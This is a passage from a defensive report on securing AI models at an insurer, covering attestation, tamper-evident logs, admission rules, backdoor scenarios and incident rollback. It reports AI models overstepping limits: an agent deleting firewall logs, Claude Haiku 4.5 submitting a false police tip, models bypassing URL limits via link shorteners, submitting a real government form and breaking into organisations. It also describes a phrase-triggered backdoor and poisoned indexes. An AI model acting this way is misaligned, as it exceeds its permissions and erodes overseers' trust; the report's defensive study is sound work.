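The challenge stops an attacker from reusing old evidence, and the temporary key ensures that someone who passes on another server's evidence can't read the model's key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement, in which the parties also agree on logging rules. If the logging program is part of the measured software, an operator who removes it changes the measurement and doesn't get the model's key.

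The format is at an early stage. In the Agentic AI Foundation's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key to approved software and withheld it from modified software. The demonstration used made-up evidence and involved no protected hardware or real weights, so it tested only the rule for releasing the key.

This format is also meant to protect the developer from its customers. An auditor at the insurer would still benefit, because the key service's records could show which weights it unlocked and for what software. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor would have to give the customer the signed measurement and link it to the encrypted connection that carries the customer's prompts. Otherwise the vendor could attest to one server and answer from another. The customer would also need to know which measurement to expect, which Cai and colleagues think requires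 open-source serving software and a way to check the hashes of the weights.

### Trust and cost

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the vendor to the chip maker. This is usually an improvement, since the chip maker gains nothing if the vendor substitutes a cheaper model. But researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring their timing or power use and by tapping their connections to memory. Someone with a stolen signing key could produce evidence for software that never ran. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the vendor, whose honesty is in question, keeps the machine in its own building.

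A correct measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved software includes a function that exports the weights, it will still pass attestation. An approved model with a backdoor will also pass, just as a backdoored model signed at release will pass a signature check.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that commits it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that a model with those weights produced the answer, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token summary would take about 15 days.

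| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Approximate cost | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The reference copy | 100 queries and 10,000 local answers | Yes |
| Replaying with the seed | The reference copy and the logged prompts | Less than the original run, for each answer checked | Yes |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever approved the software | 3–15% of the server's output | No |
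| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | 44 minutes per token | No |

Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation reduces output, using an eight-billion-weight model on one chip. Protection cut output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. For most companies, attestation is therefore the only realistic way to get evidence about every answer, despite its weaknesses. Proofs might suit a few very short outputs. At 44 minutes each, proving 200 of the sorter's labels would take about six days, and long emails could make it slower.

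### What to log

Even certainty about which model ran would not tell the auditor what it did. For that, the insurer needs a record of each request:

| Field | What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the weights, configuration and serving software, or the version name the vendor returned | To check that the approved model ran |
| Input | The prompt and any retrieved documents, or their hashes | To find hostile text |
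| Settings | Temperature and seed | To replay the answer |
| Output | The label or text | To see what the model decided |
| Tool calls | The tool, the exact arguments, the final destination and the result | To see what the model did outside the conversation |
| Identity | The model's account and the person who made the request | To establish who was responsible |
| Filter decisions | What each filter allowed or blocked, and under which rule | To see whether a safeguard failed |
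| Approvals | Who approved an action, and what they saw | To see whether the person could have noticed the problem |

The version name a vendor gives for its model is only a claim. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that vendors sign each output together with the model's version. A signature would stop a vendor from later denying the claim, but the claim could still be false. The proposal is a single-author draft for an internet standard and expires on 2 October 2026.

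The software around the model should write the log, and the model's account should have no permission to change it, or it could delete its own traces like the patching agent that wiped the firewall logs. The insurer can also make later changes visible by linking the records:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing one record changes every later hash. Someone who controls the log server could recompute the whole chain, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the server's administrators can't alter. With hourly copies, nobody can secretly rewrite more than about the last hour of records.

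### Central monitoring and privacy

The model server can send the insurer's security operations centre a short record of the time, model hash, account, type of action, destination and filter result. The centre doesn't need every email the sorter reads, so the full text can stay in a separate store with tighter access. Analysts can use the records to set alerts for a model hash that isn't in the inventory, a sudden rise in the share of "routine" labels, or a series of blocked tool calls.

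Comparing logs from different systems is especially useful. If the gateway records a connection from the model server but the model's log has no matching tool call, either the log is incomplete or something else on the server made the connection. The insurer couldn't learn this from the model's log alone, however well it had protected that log.

If the sorter reads 10,000 emails a month of about 5 kilobytes each, storing the text takes about 50 megabytes. Storing the model's activations takes far more space. A typical model with eight billion weights produces roughly 260 kilobytes of activations per token if the server saves one set from each layer. For emails of 1,000 tokens, that comes to about 2.6 terabytes a month, which few companies will want to keep.

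Privacy is the harder problem, because the log duplicates medical reports and bank details and gives more people access to them. The insurer could store only hashes, but an auditor can use a hash only to confirm a text that someone else has kept, not to recover a deleted one. Hashes can also reveal short entries, because anyone could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit policy numbers in seconds and look for a match. The insurer should therefore use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

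A reasonable compromise is to put hashes in the permanent chain, keep the encrypted text in a separate store, and delete the text after a fixed period. Deletion leaves the chain intact, but nobody can replay the decision afterwards, so the period should be at least as long as it takes to discover a problem. If the insurer checks in September which of March's "routine" claims were fraudulent, deleting emails after 90 days would destroy the evidence before anyone looked for it.

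### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip described a sighting of someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave none. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

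Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also had a record of the tip in the website's files, but it was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police didn't know that a model had written it.

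Anthropic's transcript was enough to reconstruct what the model had written and to suggest that it was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. This evidence existed from the first day, but no person or program looked at it promptly and recognised that a form on a police website was a problem. A better log would therefore not have shortened the delay. The tip did no known harm.

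Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes other cases that show why the details of a tool call matter, and calls their real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal, one model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A log entry containing only "form submitted" would have looked the same for the practice copy and the real form. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, so a log of the short links alone would not have shown which sites the models visited.

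Anthropic had already found its models' break-ins at three organisations by reviewing old transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It has since added faster checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new measures against the October behaviours blocked every reported case when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures would block new ones.

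A company that reviews its own logs has to decide how many alerts it can handle. If the insurer's assistants make 10,000 tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts get 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than eight hours, which is a full-time job for one person. The insurer could reduce the load by reviewing only actions that affect outsiders or move money, and by blocking actions that no assistant should ever take, such as submitting forms on unfamiliar websites.

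The timing of the review should depend on how soon an action becomes hard to reverse. If a "routine" label leads to a payment within three days, a weekly review will often find fraud only after the money has gone.

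## One model from purchase to retirement in the security stack

The insurer already has people and tools for buying software, running it and responding to break-ins, and they can handle most checks on a model. The claims sorter also needs a validation team that can reject a model and a rule that stops servers from loading unapproved models. Much of the arrangement below comes from proposals rather than companies' experience, and the thresholds are examples.

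| Stage | Who does the work, and with what | Evidence | Rule | Who may override it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Claims department; usual purchase form | What each label triggers; cost of a wrong label | A named owner and a limit on automatic actions | Nobody | No download |
| Intake | Security team; isolated download server | Signature, hashes, file format, AI-BOM | Expected publisher; weights-only format | Head of security, for a missing signature | File stays in quarantine |
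| Validation | Validation team; test server | Backdoor scan; 500 hostile emails | At most 16 failures | Chief risk officer, with tighter limits on use | Data scientists fix or replace the model |
| Deployment | Server team; admission rule | Signed approval for this exact file | Every condition holds | Chief risk officer, for an expired approval | Old version keeps running |
| Operation | Security operations centre; central logs | Model records; random checks of claims | Alert thresholds | Shift leader, for one day | Analyst holds payments |
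| Update | Data scientists and validators; build pipeline | Same tests on old and new versions | No clear worsening | Head of validation | Old version keeps running |
| Incident | Incident commander; rollback scripts | Logs; copies of weights | Confirmed manipulation | Nobody | Clerks sort the mail |
| Retirement | Server and identity teams | List of accounts, copies and dependent systems | Nothing still uses the model | Records manager, to keep an archive | Owner stays responsible |

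The people who build the sorter can't approve it alone. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule, that a data scientist and a security engineer both approve every version. At the insurer, a validator should give the second approval, because a validator is better placed to judge the test results.

An override needs a reason, an expiry date and a record. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Policy as code* (2026) has a useful sample rule that blocks the deletion of a critical database unless someone has marked it with explicit permission. The mark makes the exception visible on the database itself. But anyone who can add the mark can grant the exception, so the insurer must allow only the people in the table to add it.

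### Request, intake and validation

The claims department fills in the usual form and also states what happens automatically when the model is wrong. In this case, the claims software pays any claim of up to €500 that the sorter labels "routine". The validators can then set the pass mark according to what a wrong label costs.

The security team writes down the expected publisher before anyone downloads the model. IBM, for example, tells users to check its signed Granite models against one IBM email address, after confirming that no one has added, removed or changed files. The check would stop a backdoored copy from an unknown account, even if the attacker had signed it. A model that passes goes into the insurer's own store, and the servers load models only from there.

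Now suppose the attacker has broken into a real publisher's release process, so the backdoored model carries a genuine signature. The backdoor scan misses the long trigger phrase, and none of the 500 hostile emails contains it. The finished sorter fails on 12 of those emails and the validators approve it, so the later stages have to deal with the backdoor.

### The admission rule

Many companies run their programs on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs on a group of servers called a cluster. Before it starts a program, Kubernetes can check the request against a set of rules and refuse it. A rule for the sorter could look like this:

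```
when a server asks to load model M for service S:

  REQUIRE M comes from the insurer's own store, identified by its hash
  REQUIRE the insurer's release signature on M is valid
  REQUIRE a signed AI-BOM for M names the base model and its publisher
  REQUIRE the base model is not on the recall list
  REQUIRE a builder and a validator both signed the approval of M
  REQUIRE the approval covers service S and has not expired
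  REQUIRE S can only read the claims mailbox and set labels

  if every requirement holds:
      load M
  else if only the expiry date fails, and the chief risk officer
          signed an exception for M in the last 7 days:
      load M and alert security
  else:
      refuse M, keep the old version running and alert security
```

The rule uses the hash because a name such as "sorter-latest" can later point to a different file. It runs only when a program starts, so adding a base model to the recall list won't stop a sorter that is already running. The insurer should therefore check running models against the rule every day. It must also decide what happens if the checking program crashes. Refusing every model that tries to start is safer than admitting them all, but a sorter that stops then can't restart until someone repairs the checker.

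In *AI-BOM at Admission*, the engineer Mikhalev (2026) describes building a working version of such a rule. The cluster accepts a model only if it comes from an internal store and has a trusted signature, a signed AI-BOM and a permitted licence. It refused a model signed with the trusted key because the model's AI-BOM declared GPL version 3, and the site allowed only the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. Mikhalev tests the rules daily and after every change, using one model that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse, each for a different fault or missing item.

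This is good evidence that a cluster can enforce such rules, although this one is a public reference design rather than a company's production system. A licence isn't a security property, but the same method could check the publisher or a recall list. The backdoored sorter would pass if its paperwork was in order. The cluster was supposed to have no outside connection, but until 20 October traffic could leave through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An admission test from 18 October had worked as intended despite this gap, so a company has to test its network limits separately.

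Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a ready-made add-on that checks a model's signature before the program using it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. Red Hat lists the add-on in its software catalogue, though Sigstore described it as an early proof of concept. It checks only programs that carry a particular label. An engineer who forgets the label skips the check, so the cluster needs a second rule that refuses unlabelled programs. The DevConf.CZ conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) combined the add-on with a policy tool that blocks unsigned models. According to the talk, companies sign and verify ordinary software packages for clusters but "almost never" do so for models.

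### The monthly update

The data scientists retrain the sorter every month on recent emails. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature at every handover, including when the model becomes the starting point for more training. The check before retraining is easy to forget because the base model is already on the insurer's disk.

New training emails need a trusted set for comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a set of verified clean examples at least 10% the size of the training data. For 100,000 training emails, that means checking 10,000, which would take one clerk about a month at a minute each. The insurer can reuse most of the set, so it mainly has to do this work once.

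The validators run the same hostile emails through the old and new versions. The new version then labels live mail for a few days while the claims software still acts on the old version's labels. If their labels differ unusually often, someone looks at the emails before the new version goes to the admission rule.

### From a log entry to an alert

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that a model's logs also include an identifier that links records of the same request across systems. Even so, an analyst can't learn anything from a single record of the label "routine", so the alert has to compare many records.

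The insurer could run a simple word-count classifier on the same emails as a second opinion. Suppose that 400 times a month the classifier wants a fraud check and the sorter answers "routine". Nobody has time to investigate 13 such cases a day. The alert therefore also requires that at least three of these emails in one week share a phrase of five or more words that was very rare the year before. One Thursday an analyst receives this alert:

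- The sorter labelled seven emails "routine" in six days, against the second classifier.
- All seven contain "as agreed with your regional office", which appeared in no email last year.
- The model is claims sorter version 3, and its hash matches the approval.
- The claims are for €410 to €495, just below the €500 limit. The claims software has paid four and will pay the other three within two days.

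The analyst first holds the three payments, which requires no approval. The matching hash makes a swapped file unlikely. A script the data scientists prepared in advance then removes the phrase from the seven emails and runs them through a test copy of the sorter. Six labels change to "fraud check". The script also adds the phrase to 50 emails from known fraud cases, and 47 of their labels change to "routine". The analyst calls the incident commander.

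If the shared phrase had come from a law firm's standard letter, removing it would have made little difference. An alert that read "anomalous model behaviour, score 0.83" would have left the analyst with nothing to test. This alert would still miss a backdoor triggered by a topic, or a fraudster who sends one claim a fortnight, so the insurer also needs its random checks of "routine" claims.

### Rolling back a model, an adapter or an index

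In CoSAI's example of divided duties, the incident commander decides to take a model offline, the machine learning engineers do it, and the lawyers advise. CoSAI also wants the weights and other evidence copied before anyone changes the system. Because the payments are on hold, the insurer has the few minutes this takes.

Which file the engineers restore depends on where the fault is. Fine-tuning often leaves the downloaded model unchanged and stores the new weights in an adapter, a much smaller file that the server loads alongside the model. Switching back to last month's adapter is quick. To see whether that would help, the data scientists add the phrase to the 50 fraud emails and run them through the model with each adapter they have kept. If the labels had first changed with November's adapter, the November training emails would be the likely cause, and the team could restore October's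 adapter.

In this case they change with every adapter. The fault is probably in the base model or in the emails the insurer has used from the start, so no earlier version of the sorter is safe. The insurer needs a fallback that shares nothing with the sorter. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing "safe mode" models in which security takes priority over performance, and the word-count classifier could serve as one. At a minute per email, one full-time clerk could also replace the sorter for a while, since it handles 10,000 emails a month, or about 450 per working day.

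The summarising assistant has a different weak point, its retrieval index, which is a searchable store of text passages. The insurer's software looks up policy wording there before it calls the vendor's model. If someone gets a document with hostile instructions into the index, replacing the model won't help. CoSAI's steps are to quarantine the source, remove the poisoned text and rebuild the embeddings used for search. Restoring yesterday's copy of the index is faster, but the team then has to screen everything that arrived since and add back what is legitimate.

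Rollback doesn't undo past decisions. The claims team has to search the logs for earlier emails with the phrase, reopen those claims, and find every summary that used the poisoned passage. The insurer may also have to tell its regulator. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, can require financial firms to report AI incidents that affect critical processes or IT systems.

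CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes written procedures, in a standard format, for some of these attacks, including poisoned training data, prompt injection and poisoned indexes. The insurer should still rehearse them, because a rollback script that nobody has run for months may not work. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and regular tests of restoring from backups.

### Retirement

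When the insurer replaces the sorter, the server team removes the old sorter's approval so that nobody can start it again by accident. A version kept for rollback is on standby rather than retired, so it still needs a valid approval and must stay on the list of models to check.

The identity team closes the sorter's account and cancels its keys. Such accounts are easy to forget. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an estimate that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. The paper proposes granting access only for the length of a task and withdrawing it automatically. That would suit the monthly training job, which needs the claims archive for only a few hours. The paper doesn't report a company that has tried the whole scheme.

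The insurer should keep an encrypted copy of the weights, the AI-BOM and the approvals for as long as customers can dispute the sorter's decisions. The owner checks other AI-BOMs for systems built on the sorter before closing the file.

### The vendor's model

The insurer can't hash, scan or roll back the model that summarises files for adjusters, but it can test the model with queries and limit what the surrounding software does with the answers. The contract has to cover much of the rest. Lawyers at the US firm Foley have suggested terms for manufacturers that buy AI systems, and most would suit an insurer too.

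| What the insurer does for the sorter | What the contract could require for the vendor's model |
|---|---|
| Records the base model, data and software | An AI-BOM and a history of the model's training and testing, updated after changes |
| Tests each update before use | Notice of material changes before they take effect |
| Watches for recalled components | Prompt notice of compromised components and data problems |
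| Keeps logs and copies as evidence | Preservation of evidence, and cooperation in investigations |
| Has validators inspect the records | Audit rights, or a review by an independent third party |
| Traces the model's supply chain | The same duties for the vendor's own suppliers |

If the vendor won't disclose some details, Foley suggests that the vendor deposit them with a third party or share them under stricter confidentiality. Foley also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for a court case or forensic investigation.

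A medium-sized insurer probably won't get all of this from a large vendor. It should push hardest for notice of changes and for continued access to the previous version for, say, 90 days, a term that isn't on Foley's list. The insurer could then test the new version first and go back if the summaries get worse. If it lacked these terms, its only options would be to switch vendors or have adjusters read the files themselves.

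CoSAI makes the vendor responsible for the model's basic robustness and the customer responsible for filtering, controlling what goes into the prompt, and detecting incidents. The insurer therefore still needs its own logs. As a counterpart to the admission rule, the gateway allows only the summarising software to call the vendor, and that software stops if the vendor returns a version name that the validators haven't approved. This check wouldn't catch a false version name, so the insurer also needs its monthly comparison of answers to fixed prompts.

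### What the tests of such pipelines found

*SecMLOps* is a framework for building security into every stage of a model's life, with eight staff roles. Its case study is a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, and the main measure is the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians the system fails to detect:

| Condition | Without defences | With SecMLOps defences |
|---|---|---|
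| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training data | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Images altered in one step (FGSM) | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Two kinds of altered image combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The framework requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under attack. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, the unprotected model kept about 71% under the one-step attack and would have failed, while the protected model kept about 96%.

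These are large improvements, but they come from training techniques such as showing the model altered images in advance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the eight roles, the two approvals or the incident plan made any difference. Combining early stopping with training on altered images sometimes did as well as the full set of defences. It is also uncertain how much the defences reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison in the paper, the miss rate rose from 11.3% to 16.35% with the defences on, a much bigger increase than in the first row of the table.

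The defences raised the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds, and monitoring took another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time. Eight extra milliseconds matter in a car, but for 10,000 emails a month they would add up to 80 seconds. The insurer's main expense would be staff, for which the paper gives no figure.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, address a different problem: two assessors can look at the same pipeline and reach different conclusions. Their method scores each control from 0 to 3 using files that anyone can inspect. It then works out how feasible each of 54 attack techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is. The strength of a defence is

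m = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

If any core defence against an attack has a strength of 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility score, 3. The researchers broke four properties of the scoring program down into 302 separate checks, and an automated prover confirmed all four properties. One property is that strengthening a control can never raise an attack's feasibility score. These proofs show that the program applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules predict successful attacks.

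The researchers scored five open-source AI projects, then rescored them as if up to eight controls in each were at the maximum. Every project's total improved, but each still had at least 19 attacks at the highest level because other core defences were missing. The researchers also actually added a software bill of materials and automatic code scanning to two of the projects, which made only one attack less feasible in each. A company could use results like these to see that more measures of the same kind won't fix its worst weakness.

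Two assessors gave identical scores in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 97%. A one-point difference can still matter, because the step from 0 to 1 can take an attack out of the top category. The method also rates the controls, not the model. One control gets full marks if release automatically requires a backdoor check, whether or not the check can find a backdoor, so the backdoored sorter could get an excellent score.

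### How each view would change the design

Supporters of extending existing controls would keep most of the admission rule, since it relies on signatures, hashes, inventories and account permissions, which they already know. They might replace the validator's signature with an automatic test in the build pipeline. The test is cheaper and lets the monthly update go out the same day, but the team that builds the sorter may also choose the test.

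Supporters of independent validation consider the two signatures on the approval the most important line. They would let validators withdraw an approval at any time and have them do the random checks of "routine" claims. They would also be the most willing to turn down a vendor that refuses an audit. This would raise the insurer's salary costs and slow its releases.

Supporters of containment would tighten the last requirement, on what the service can do. They would drop the €500 automatic payment and let the sorter add a fraud check but never remove one. The fraudster would then have gained nothing from the seven emails in the worked alert, and the backdoor scan would matter much less. But clerks would have to review thousands of small claims that the software now pays automatically.

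### Where a small firm should start

A firm with two IT staff can't fill eight roles. Zhang and colleagues accept that small teams may have to combine them, which weakens the separation between builder and checker. Such a firm should first limit what a wrong answer can trigger, for example by capping automatic payments. This may take only an afternoon, requires no knowledge of machine learning and also works for a vendor's model.

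Next, the firm should list its models, recording the source and version of each, and the hash where it has the file. It should accept only weights-only files from publishers it can identify. It should also keep the previous version of any model it runs and practise switching back. Then someone who didn't build the system, such as a claims handler who knows how people cheat, should write 50 hostile emails. Even if the model withstands all 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, so the cap on payments should stay. The firm can put off an automated admission rule until it has more models than one person can track.
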